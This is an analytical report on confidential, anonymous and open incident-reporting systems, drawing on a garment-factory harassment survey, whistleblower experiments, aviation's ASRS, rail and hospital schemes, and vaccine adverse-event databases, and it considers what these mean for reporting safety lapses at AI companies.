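The best evidence about reporters comes from a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh with more than 25,000 workers. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers from two of its plants by phone, outside working hours. They asked whether the workers' line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They analysed about 2,140 of the interviews, after discarding those conducted by one interviewer who had not followed the procedure.

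Some workers answered a direct question, while others answered under hard garbling, in which software changed one "no" in five to "yes". Interviewers explained that anyone who said "yes" would not be the only one, because the system would record at least one "yes" for every five workers. The interviewers still heard the real answers over the phone, so the method protected workers from their employer and from leaks of the records, but not from the interviewers.

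| Harassment by supervisor | Direct question, control group | Increase under hard garbling | All workers asked directly | All workers under hard garbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) | 2.8% | 7.7% |

In the control group, interviewers also asked about the worker's team and made no special effort to build rapport. The group had about 400 members, so the 1.5 per cent who reported physical harassment were about six people, and one or two more would have changed the 290 per cent figure a great deal. The increases in percentage points are more reliable. The last two columns, which use everyone in the survey, also show physical harassment reports tripling.

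The figures for hard garbling are estimates of how many workers actually said "yes". To derive them, let *p* be the share of workers who say "yes", *g* the share of "no" answers that the software switches, and *r* the share of answers that end up recorded as "yes". The software records all of *p* as "yes", plus a fraction *g* of everyone else:

*r = p + g(1 − p)*

Multiplying out the bracket gives *r = g + p(1 − g)*. Subtracting *g* from both sides and dividing by *1 − g* gives the estimator:

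*p = (r − g) / (1 − g)*

Suppose the software changes one "no" in five to "yes" and records 246 "yes" answers from 1,000 workers. The share of workers who complained is then *p* = (0.246 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.0575, so about 58 workers complained and the software added the other 188. If a supervisor stole the records and found a worker's "yes", the chance that the worker had complained would be 58 in 246, or 24 per cent, compared with 100 per cent under direct questioning.

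This protection makes the estimate less precise. If the software switched each answer independently at random, the number switched in this example would typically vary by about 12 from one survey to the next, compared with only 58 real complaints. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this noise by marking exactly two of every ten consecutive workers in advance for an automatic "yes", which cuts the variation in the example to about 3. However, anyone who knows the rule and sees three "yes" answers in a block of ten can tell that at least one person complained.

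Garbling might have raised reports only because it confused workers or because the long explanation reassured them. About 9 per cent of workers got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as "no", garbling still raised reports by between 3.6 and 3.8 points. They also asked everyone another sensitive question directly, about whether supervisors obstructed requests for leave. Workers who had just answered the garbled questions were no more likely to say "yes", which suggests they understood that the protection had ended. Boudreau and colleagues still do not consider the matter settled, and propose a trial in which the software switches only one answer in a hundred but the interviewer uses the same reassuring words.

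Boudreau and colleagues cite tests by Chuang and others in which many respondents who were told to randomise their own answers ignored the instruction and gave the safest answer. They also cite laboratory experiments by Chassang and Zehnder, in which ignoring the instruction undermined deniability over repeated rounds, while hard garbling remained effective.

### Removing identifying details

For some workers, interviewers left out the questions about their production team and supervisor. Omitting them did not significantly increase reports of any kind of harassment. The estimated effects were about 1 point for threats, half a point for sexual harassment and 3 points for physical harassment.

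As with Young's reply channel, the change may still have had an effect. For physical harassment, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 6, which would be larger than the rise from hard garbling. Leaving out the questions also did little to make workers anonymous. The company's personnel department had supplied their telephone numbers, so a suspicious worker could assume that the caller knew, or could find out, their team. The result is therefore better evidence about removing a few questions from a survey than about real anonymity.

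But leaving out the questions means there are no team names, so nobody can tell whether complaints concern one supervisor or twenty. Using the answers that included teams, the researchers estimated that 25 per cent of teams had at least one complaint of physical harassment and 40 per cent had at least one of sexual harassment, so dismissing a few supervisors would not solve the problem.

They also concluded that victims were often isolated. Only 14 per cent of the teams with one complaint of physical harassment had a second, and for sexual harassment the figure was 8 per cent. A company that acted only on two matching complaints would then miss most cases. But the estimates used answers from about seven workers per team, while teams averaged 53 members, so much of the apparent isolation could come from asking so few people. If 5.7 per cent of a 53-person team would complain of physical harassment,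 that is about three people. If complaints were scattered at random at that rate, only about 17 per cent of seven-person samples with one complaint would contain another.

### Did protection bring out lies?

More reports are only an improvement if enough of them are true, and Boudreau and colleagues had no independent record of harassment to check the answers against. They thought false complaints were unlikely because being a victim carries a stigma, but they considered whether ambitious workers might lie to remove a supervisor and take the job. Supervisors usually have at least eight years of schooling, so such lies should have been more common among workers with that much education. The researchers found no consistent pattern of this kind.

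Respondents also had little to gain from lying in this survey. Senior managers saw only overall totals, and no supervisor lost a job or a promotion because of an answer. The researchers warn that linking recorded complaints to promotions would encourage malicious reports, whereas sending a supervisor on a training course probably would not.

In laboratory games, researchers can give people a reason to lie and measure how many do. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, built a game in which some employees were more productive than others, so an employer might dismiss someone for poor work or as punishment for reporting. A less productive employee could therefore use whistleblower protection to avoid dismissal. Legal protection led to false reports, which made each report less informative to the prosecutor, so more reports did not necessarily lead to more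 investigations.

In a 2016 experiment at the University of Hamburg, 147 students played a game that distinguished between two kinds of protection for people who complain. A manager could embezzle money at the expense of a third player. The employee said in advance whether they would file a complaint if the manager embezzled, and whether they would if the manager didn't. The manager then chose between investing money with the employee, which could benefit both, and taking some of the employee's money. *Anonymity* meant that the manager made this choice before learning whether the employee had complained. *Immunity* meant that the manager could not take money from anyone who had complained, truthfully or not.

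| Protection | Would report embezzlement | Would report an honest manager | Likelihood ratio | Managers who embezzled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 5.5 | 41% | 79% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 3.8 | 32% | 64% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 2.8 | 24% | 47% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 1.6 | 8% | 13% |

The likelihood ratios and precision are calculated from the other columns. Each report became weaker evidence as reporting became safer, which Pei and Strulovici's model predicts. The increases under anonymity alone were too small to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. Immunity clearly increased false reports, because an employee who expected the manager to take their money could prevent it by filing a complaint, whether or not the complaint was true.

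Precision fell to 13 per cent in the last row mostly because embezzlement had nearly disappeared, leaving employees little to report truthfully. If managers had still embezzled 41 per cent of the time with both protections in force, about 53 per cent of reports would have been true. A channel that deters wrongdoing can therefore look less accurate than one that doesn't, so anyone judging a channel by its precision also needs some idea of how much wrongdoing there was.

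Managers in the game were also less likely to invest in their employee with both protections in place (17 per cent) than under anonymity alone (34 per cent). Every complaint automatically led to an investigation, so no recipient could become sceptical in the way that prosecutors could in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment.

Guthrie cites work by Kaplan and Schultz suggesting that people may be less inclined to use existing channels once an anonymous one is available. If so, some of the anonymous reports a company receives would otherwise have come with a name, and the company has gained fewer reports than the new channel received. The research measured what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than what they did.

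### From auditors and garment workers to AI researchers

Backdated invoices are relatively easy to investigate, because investigators can compare them with the freight company's records. Deciding whether an AI model was dangerous to release takes expert judgement, and readers who cannot assess the argument may rely more on who is making it. The penalty for anonymity could then be larger than the 6.5 points in Young's experiment. His participants were accountants and compliance staff, so his results can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

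Each of Young's participants also had only one report to consider, and could choose to investigate it despite some doubts. An office with 200 reports and time to read 20 has to rank them. Suppose half are anonymous, the office reads those that seem most credible, and its credibility ratings for signed and anonymous reports follow bell curves with the same gap and spread as Young's. A signed report would then be about twice as likely to be read as an anonymous one. A small difference in credibility that had no visible effect on budgets could therefore matter a great deal when an office has far more reports than it can read.

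Experiments with students playing for an average of about €10 show how people respond when a false report pays, but they can't show how many AI engineers would lie to protect a job and a large amount of equity. Like the economic models, the games leave out honest mistakes, because the employees knew for certain whether the manager had embezzled.

The garment workers faced real supervisors who could retaliate, which makes the survey the most realistic of these experiments. Its main limitation for AI companies is that the method provides weak evidence in small groups. Suppose that software asked the question of the eight people who knew about the stopped test, and switched each "no" to "yes" independently with a one-in-five chance. The chance of recording two or more "yes" answers would be about 50 per cent if nobody complained and about 79 per cent if one person did. Two or more "yes" answers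 would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6.

Hard garbling would work better in a survey of a whole company. A regulator could ask a thousand technical staff whether a manager had cut short a safety test they worked on in the past year. The estimator would give the number of people who answered "yes", but not the number of tests cut short, because several people might have worked on the same test. It would give no dates or model names, so the regulator would still have to find the tests in the company's records.

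## Aviation and rail: confidential reports to an independent body

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

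The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a national reporting programme in spring 1975. It had received no reports after six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) implies that there were a few, since it describes a roughly tenfold rise afterwards. Pilots had reason to be wary, because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences, and many in aviation believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near-collisions. The airline pilots' union insisted that someone other than the FAA receive the reports.

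The FAA turned to NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports, of which 1,407 contained information relevant to safety (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, 1976).

The FAA had already promised in 1975 to waive penalties for people who reported, so immunity alone was not enough to win pilots over. But immunity does seem to matter. Between 1968 and 1971 the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near-collisions and withdrew immunity after about a year. Reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. Neither episode isolates a single cause. When NASA took over, for example, the FAA also persuaded pilots' and controllers' organisations to recommend the new system to their members.

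### One report, from arrival to destruction

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and strays into airspace without permission. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's rules describe what happens if the pilot reports it:

1. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. An identification strip at the top gives the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.
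3. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the name attached. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix the problem.
4. The analysts select some reports for fuller study and may telephone the pilot with questions. In the late 1970s they wanted to call about 16 per cent of reporters and reached about 70 per cent of those.
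5. NASA returns the strip to the pilot, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. Analysts remove other identifying details. In the public database, for instance, the airport becomes "ZZZ".
6. The edited report enters the database, and NASA destroys the original.

The report is therefore confidential when it arrives and anonymous by the end of the process. The analysts need the name only while they may have questions. Keeping it longer would risk exposing the pilot through theft, a court order or an employee's carelessness. The returned strip also lets the pilot prove later that they filed a report. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

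The disadvantage is that NASA cannot contact the pilot again if a new question comes up a year later, or build a record of which reporters have been reliable.

### The waiver and the people who file for protection

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what the pilot gets in return. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

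- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The FAA also promises not to use ASRS reports as evidence against anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It can still act on evidence from elsewhere, such as a controller who saw the aircraft stray, and the pilot needs the waiver in those cases.

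Originally, one report protected everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA dropped its investigation when it learned a report existed. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. He also said at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. After protests from across the industry, the FAA kept the waiver but limited it to the person who filed the report and excluded people with earlier violations.

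Some pilots clearly file to protect themselves. In AVweb's *NASA Forms*, a flying instructor warns colleagues to keep their forms ready because a local control tower is reporting so many pilots. It is harder to say how common this is. Defenders of the waiver argued in 1979 that only about 3 per cent of reports concerned enforcement. That figure appears to count only reports that matched incidents the FAA had asked NASA about, which would leave out pilots who feared an investigation that never came. According to AOPA, about 42 per cent of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking. So up to 58 per cent might involve some violation, though many of the people who filed them may also have wanted to warn others.

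A report filed for protection is strategic, but the waiver gives less reason to lie than immunity did in the Hamburg experiment. A pilot gains nothing from inventing a violation, since the waiver covers only the incident in the report. Filing for protection is more likely to produce trivial reports or accounts that play down the pilot's own part. The FAA acknowledges that some people file to reduce their culpability and says this is becoming less common, but gives no figures.

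### Why the reports cannot be counted as incidents

By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says ASRS usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although the same newsletter lists 8,846 for February.

These totals do not show how often dangerous events happen. The number of reports depends on three things:

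*reports = events × share of events that someone reports × reports per reported event*

Any of the three can change without the others. After 1979 each pilot in a two-person crew needed to file separately to be sure of the waiver, so the same mistake could produce two reports instead of one. Airlines can also forward reports from their own programmes, which raises the total even if safety hasn't changed. Intake fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in that period, so the fall doesn't show that each flight became safer.

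The public database is even more selective. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20 per cent of reports enter it, and AOPA gives about 7 per cent for the online version. Analysts choose the reports that seem most useful, so a common mistake may be rare in the database if it is already familiar. The FAA advises against using the data to estimate trends or the distribution of incidents, but considers them very effective for finding hazards.

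Finding a hazard takes far fewer reports than measuring how often it occurs. Eisenbraun describes a case in which a controller at Las Vegas told a pilot he could descend to 3,500 feet and then directed him towards high ground. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of this kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. Two reports were enough to identify the danger because anyone could confirm it by checking a map.

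NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify reports. Even honest reporters can be wrong. Flight recorders show that senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. NASA can accept this risk of error because it passes warnings only to people who can check them. An airport that receives a mistaken warning about its taxiway signs loses little by checking them.

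The closest thing to a substantiation rate comes from the system's first quarter. NASA sent 130 alerts and received 108 replies, and in 70 of those cases the recipients were taking action. This is a rough measure, because an organisation can act on a doubtful warning as a precaution or ignore a correct one. It also covers only reports that analysts thought worth an alert.

Accounts differ on how much the reports add to what regulators already know. Bond said in 1979 that the FAA's regional directors had learned nothing significant from them. NASA says the system contributed to later reforms, including the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of flight, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

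### What pilots add when their names are protected

*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* offers more direct evidence about the quality of confidential reports. It analyses 1,744 voluntary reports that pilots at one European airline wrote between 2002 and 2019 about their own errors and rule-breaking. About 60 per cent were confidential. The researchers counted the underlying causes, such as fatigue or distraction, mentioned in each report. Confidential reports averaged 1.76 causes and the others 1.22, a medium-sized difference of about half a standard deviation.

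Pilots chose which kind of report to file, so the difference may partly reflect what they were reporting. Reports of deliberate rule-breaking mentioned more causes than reports of errors, and pilots were more likely to report routine rule-breaking confidentially. But even if all 282 reports of rule-breaking had been confidential, they would account for only about 0.15 of the 0.54 difference.

A report that lists more causes is not always more accurate. "I was tired" may be an excuse or an important fact about an airline's schedules, and the researchers had no independent record to check it against. They also excluded 113 reports about other people's errors. The study therefore suggests that confidentiality helps people explain their own conduct, but does not show whether it makes accusations more reliable.

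### International rules and an Australian variant

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, requires its member states to run voluntary reporting systems and to protect the reports and their sources. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) keeps both requirements in the version of the annex that has applied since 26 November 2026. For compulsory reports, ICAO only recommends the same protection.

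ICAO's *How can a State implement an effective voluntary confidential reporting system* recommends that an independent body receive reports, because people are less likely to report if they even suspect that a regulator might punish someone. It also advises staff to accept reports at face value but verify them where possible. Its main warning is that removing names will not hide who wrote a report in a small industry where a country has only one operator of a certain aircraft and one person in a certain role. ICAO therefore recommends using confidential reports to fix systems and directing anyone who wants a person punished to a different channel.

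Australia's scheme, REPCON, gives the accused organisation a larger part than ASRS does. Staff at the transport safety bureau discuss the concern with the reporter and remove identifying details. The reporter must approve the edited text before the bureau sends it to the organisation best placed to respond, usually the one the report names. The bureau then forwards the reply to the regulator. The reporter sees a draft of the final report, with all the replies, before the bureau closes the case. The bureau can therefore consider both accounts while it can still contact the reporter. REPCON does not accept complaints about a specific individual, criminal matters or imminent threats to life.

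### Railways, where the employer has to agree

Airlines also run their own reporting programmes under agreements with the FAA and the pilots' unions. NASA notes that these programmes can collect details pilots might not send to a national system, but that an airline may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. In the early 2000s, NASA reported that most of the programmes supported sharing their data with ASRS.

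NASA applies its own model to American railways through the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, or C3RS, which began as a trial in 2007. Under ASRS, the FAA gives up its power to impose penalties, but a pilot's employer does not. C3RS also protects workers from discipline by their employer. NASA says that the regulator, the railway company and the unions set the terms in a written agreement for each site.

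This protection is stronger, but it depends on employers joining. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) found that only 23 of nearly 800 American railways had joined by August 2022. Two of the largest, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, joined early and soon left. An opinion article, Trains' *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*, says they left because they could no longer discipline workers. The largest railways promised in March 2023 to join, but by August their trade association said talks had stalled, as Luczak reported in *AAR*.

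The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a trial at one of the large railways. A 2026 federal rule also made permanent a protection that had depended on temporary waivers. According to PolicyRisk's *Train Engineers Score Permanent Certification Relief*, the rule bars participating railways from suspending or revoking a driver's certification over a close call that C3RS has accepted. The rule does not require railways to participate.

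### Which AI reports would fit

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that AI has no widely adopted equivalent of the near-miss systems in mature high-risk industries. A version of ASRS could work well for an engineer who accidentally gives a model internet access during a test, notices and cuts it off. The engineer knows what happened, other companies could make the same mistake, and the lesson would still be useful without names.

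The incentive for AI engineers would have to be different, because they do not hold a licence that a regulator could promise not to suspend. They mostly need protection from their employers. C3RS is a closer model than ASRS in this respect, and its history suggests that many companies would stay out if they could. A legal duty to report might help. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to the European Union's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of reporters, and proposes something similar for serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. But the AI Act places the duty to report on companies, so engineers would need separate protection.

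Independence would also matter. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation depends on keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

The employee who saw a manager stop a safety test early is in a very different position from most people who write to NASA. Some aviation reporters do write about other people. Bond said in 1979 that observers or third parties had reported six in ten incidents involving human error. Controllers filed nearly half of all reports then, but in February 2026 they filed 3 per cent and pilots filed 69 per cent. Each pilot now also has to file personally to get the waiver, so self-reports are probably more common today. Even a report about somebody else usually leads to a clearer chart or procedure, which pilots, airlines and the FAA all want. The AI employee accuses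 an employer and may delay a valuable release, so the company has reasons to dispute the report and look for its author.

The ASRS waiver would not help this employee, who has broken no rule. Its exclusions could even put the employee at risk. If the employee also alleged that the company had criminally misled a regulator, an office that copied NASA's rules would pass the report to prosecutors with the employee's name attached.

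Removing identifying details would be difficult too. American aviation has enough pilots and airports that replacing an airport's name with "ZZZ" can hide a reporter, but only eight people knew about the stopped test. An office could remove the date, the model and the type of test, leaving only the fact that an AI company had cut short a safety evaluation. That might prompt other companies to review their procedures, but nobody could use it to check what happened. And if the company replied that another team had finished the test, an office that had already destroyed the employee's name could not ask the employee about it.

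REPCON's procedure would suit this case better, provided the employee described the company's testing practices rather than accusing the manager personally. One REPCON case also shows that such a scheme can lead to improvements when no rule applies. Several people reported that cabin crew were becoming exhausted on a long-haul route. The regulator replied that Australia did not regulate cabin crew hours and that it could not judge how serious the problem was without specific examples. The airline voluntarily gave the crews more time to rest. An AI company would probably find it harder to agree to postpone a release than the airline did to give its crews more rest.

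## Medicine: hospital incident reports and open adverse-event databases

Doctors and nurses report mistakes and near misses through hospital channels that only staff can use. The reports come from people who were present, but these channels can miss nearly all of what goes wrong. The United States also runs public databases of suspected injuries from vaccines and medical devices. Anyone can submit a report, and the databases hold millions that are unverified, yet they have helped to expose a dangerous product.

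### Anonymous reporting in anaesthesia

Anaesthetists adopted incident reporting from aviation in the 1970s. Many hospital departments now have an online *critical incident reporting system*, where staff submit reports without giving their names. Each report describes an event that could have harmed a patient if nobody had intervened.

Researchers at Bern University Hospital in Switzerland measured how many incidents one of these systems missed, using data from a separate study in which they had stationed observers in the operating theatres and asked the team about every case. Over two months they recorded 3,668 procedures to manage a patient's airway, and judged that 101 involved a critical incident under the department's own definition. Pedersen, Nabecker and colleagues found in *Critical airway-related incidents and near misses in anaesthesia* that staff had reported only one of the 101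 incidents to the system.

The researchers interviewed 21 of the staff involved. Most trusted the system's anonymity, but some thought colleagues could always work out who had been involved, because staff talk about serious cases and the department presents some of them for teaching. Staff also tended to have a high threshold for what was worth reporting, and most were unhappy with the feedback on past reports, which stronger anonymity would not have fixed. Several chose to sign their reports, partly to get a direct reply. The interviews can't show how many of the 100 missing reports each reason explains.

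The one report led the department to change its care, but counting reports would have understated the number of incidents a hundredfold. Pedersen and colleagues recommend national databases instead of departmental ones because coworkers are less likely to recognise a case among reports from a whole country.

Confidential reporting can produce far more material. *Change in the Number of Patient Safety Reports* (Koike, Ito and colleagues, 2022) analysed 96,332 reports from one large Japanese hospital over 16 years, or about 16 a day. The safety department kept names confidential, reviewed every report, interviewed the people involved and corrected mistakes in the reports. It also promised not to blame staff and gave them regular feedback. Reports per worker rose over the period. Reports of near misses and harmless incidents increased first, and reports of incidents that needed treatment increased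 later. Koike and colleagues think staff gradually lost their fear of blame. This is plausible, but nobody counted incidents independently, so the increase could partly reflect more incidents.

The contrast with Bern does not prove that confidentiality works better than anonymity, because the hospitals also differed in training and feedback, and the Japanese system covered every kind of incident. A fair test would assign similar departments at random to anonymous or confidential reporting and, like the Bern researchers, count incidents independently.

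### Keeping reports out of court

Hospital staff may fear a lawsuit as much as they fear their employer. The American Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send staff reports, and its analysis of them, to a *patient safety organisation*, a body that the federal health department lists for this purpose. Courts generally cannot order anyone to hand over this material, and patients who sue cannot use it as evidence. These protections have narrow exceptions, including for some criminal cases. The law also forbids hospitals from punishing employees for reporting in good faith.

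This privilege lets the receiving body know who wrote a report and question the author. It does not cover the patient's medical record, which a court can still obtain. A similar privilege for AI companies would need the same limit. It could protect an engineer's candid account of a failed test, but if it also covered the test logs, a company could hide the logs by attaching them to a report.

In England's National Health Service, staff report incidents to their own hospital, which investigates and passes the reports, without the staff's names, to a national database. National staff look for patterns and issue alerts. The first such database, the National Reporting and Learning System, began in 2003 and was receiving more than two million reports a year by about 2020. Learn from Patient Safety Events fully replaced it in 2024. The national staff don't need names because the hospital can still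 find the witnesses. This arrangement would not work if the local organisation were itself under suspicion, as in the case of the stopped test.

### Databases that anyone can add to

Since 1990, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has collected reports of health problems after vaccination. Two federal agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), run it. Patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers can file reports, and the law requires doctors and manufacturers to report certain events. CDC's *About VAERS and the Collected Data* encourages doctors to report any significant illness after vaccination, even if they are not sure the vaccine caused it.

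Anyone can file a report with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), but its staff do some checking. If a report describes a serious event, they ask for more information, such as health records. They may review a report that looks fabricated before adding it to the database. Knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime. VAERS works more like a confidential channel than an anonymous one, because its staff can often contact the reporter or the patient's doctor.

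But follow-up can be slow. A 2023 investigation by The BMJ, a medical journal, described a man who reported a rare and dangerous lung condition after vaccination. He learned from his doctor's office that VAERS had requested his records, then heard nothing for a year. The investigation concluded that VAERS was not meeting its own standards.

MAUDE, the FDA's database for medical devices, relies more on companies. Federal rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Much of MAUDE's content therefore comes from the company whose product is under suspicion, which is often also best able to examine the device. The FDA can ask a manufacturer for more information, but publishing a report does not mean the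 agency has confirmed it.

### Why a count cannot show harm

Some people fall ill soon after a vaccination by coincidence. To find out whether a vaccine causes an illness, researchers need to estimate the excess:

*excess cases = cases among vaccinated people − cases expected in the same people without the vaccine*

A count of reports omits cases that nobody reported and doesn't show how many people received the vaccine. A batch given to more people will normally produce more reports, even if it is no more dangerous than the rest. The Washington Informer describes how a group opposed to vaccination used VAERS to argue that certain batches, or "hot lots", were dangerous.

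Analysts who don't know how many doses were given can still compare reports about one vaccine with reports about others. The *proportional reporting ratio* is the share of reports about one vaccine that mention a problem, divided by the same share for other vaccines. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about a new vaccine mention a bowel obstruction, compared with 50 of 10,000 reports about other vaccines. The ratio is 4, which would justify a closer look. The table shows how additional reports could change the ratio.

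| Additional reports | Share for the new vaccine | Share for other vaccines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.5% | 4 |
| 20 invented obstructions after the new vaccine | 3.9% | 0.5% | 7.8 |
| 3,000 sore arms after the new vaccine | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 |
| 5,000 about another vaccine, 250 of them obstructions | 2% | 2% | 1 |

Twenty false reports nearly double the ratio, but many honest reports about sore arms hide the problem completely. The last row shows *masking*, in which reports about one product conceal a problem with another. In *Wiseman Testimony*, Wiseman (2026) told a Senate committee that masking undermined the search for problems with COVID-19 vaccines. According to the testimony, the CDC's procedures required the simple ratio, while the FDA was to use a more complex statistical model. Such models give less weight to ratios based on few reports, but that does not by itself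 remove masking.

### Hoaxes, lawsuits and public misuse

In 2004, anaesthetist James Laidler reported to VAERS that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. According to Vice's *Anti-Vaxxers Misuse Federal Data to Falsely Claim COVID Vaccines Are Dangerous*, he wanted to show that people should treat the data with caution. The hoax showed that someone could submit an absurd report, but it did not show how many plausible false reports the database contains.

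Lawsuits have distorted the figures much more. Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, searched the text of VAERS reports for signs of litigation. The medical blog Respectful Insolence (2008) says that half of the 2002 reports of what the database called mental retardation were connected with lawsuits, which means litigation had doubled that year's count. Some of those reports may have described real illnesses, but the increase reflected lawyers' activity, and a researcher could have mistaken it for a growing danger.

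Media attention also raises the number of reports, as Scott, a doctor, notes in the CIDRAP opinion article *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*. An agency that issues a warning and asks people to report similar cases therefore cannot tell how much of any increase in reports is due to its own request.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, opponents of vaccination cited VAERS reports as proof of injuries. Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines, made a related mistake in a November 2025 memo to staff about 96 child deaths reported after COVID-19 vaccination between 2021 and 2024. He wrote that at least 10 were related to the vaccines and that "the real number is higher".

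FDA scientists completed their review a week later, after examining the available medical records and autopsies. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, another opinion article, gives their conclusions:

| Did the vaccine cause the death? | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Impossible to assess | 27 |

"Possible" meant that the timing fitted but that a disease or another drug could also explain the death. Prasad's memo treated possible cases as related to the vaccine, but even by that standard the review found seven such deaths, not ten. The scientists still recommended a prominent warning about heart inflammation. They could not judge more than a quarter of the reports, which contained too little information.

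### Faster publication and payment for reports

Several changes in 2025 and 2026 made reports easier to file and read, but did less to establish whether they are correct. Before May 2025, the public VAERS data included only the first report for each combination of patient, vaccine and dose. CDC's *VAERS Event Details* explains that the agencies then expanded public access. Readers who compare totals from before and after the change may mistake extra records for extra patients.

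In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which displays VAERS data alongside reports about drugs and other products. The agency planned to move MAUDE's reports there by the end of May. The platform publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* said it was unclear how the agency would verify claims at that speed.

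Reviewing every report carefully would be very expensive. The FDA had been handling about 6 million reports a year, in databases that cost about $37 million a year to run. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter from a handbook on accident reporting, cites an estimate that NASA's aviation system once spent about $100 on each report. At that price, the FDA would need about $600 million a year.

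In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (2026) announced further measures. According to Scott's article, they include a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected vaccine injuries, a requirement that electronic health records capture them, and a way to file reports by phone. Scott welcomes easier filing because VAERS receives reports of only a fraction of adverse events, but objects that nobody would verify the injuries doctors were paid to report. Payment might well bring in true reports that busy doctors now skip. It would also bring in more reports of health problems that followed vaccination by coincidence, so a rise in reports after payments began would not be evidence of a rise in injuries.

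### From 15 reports to a controlled study

The best argument for open intake is that it can reveal harms too rare for clinical trials to detect. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison group had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but it gave officials a reason to watch VAERS for this condition.

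By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after the vaccine. Staff telephoned doctors and parents for details, and X-rays or other scans confirmed every case. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* also estimated how many cases to expect by chance. Before the vaccine existed, hospitals in New York had treated 51 cases a year for every 100,000 infants. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so the number expected in the week after a dose was:

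*1,500,000 × (1/52) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15*

The reports included only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June, when the dose estimate ended, so the vaccine looked harmless from the raw count.

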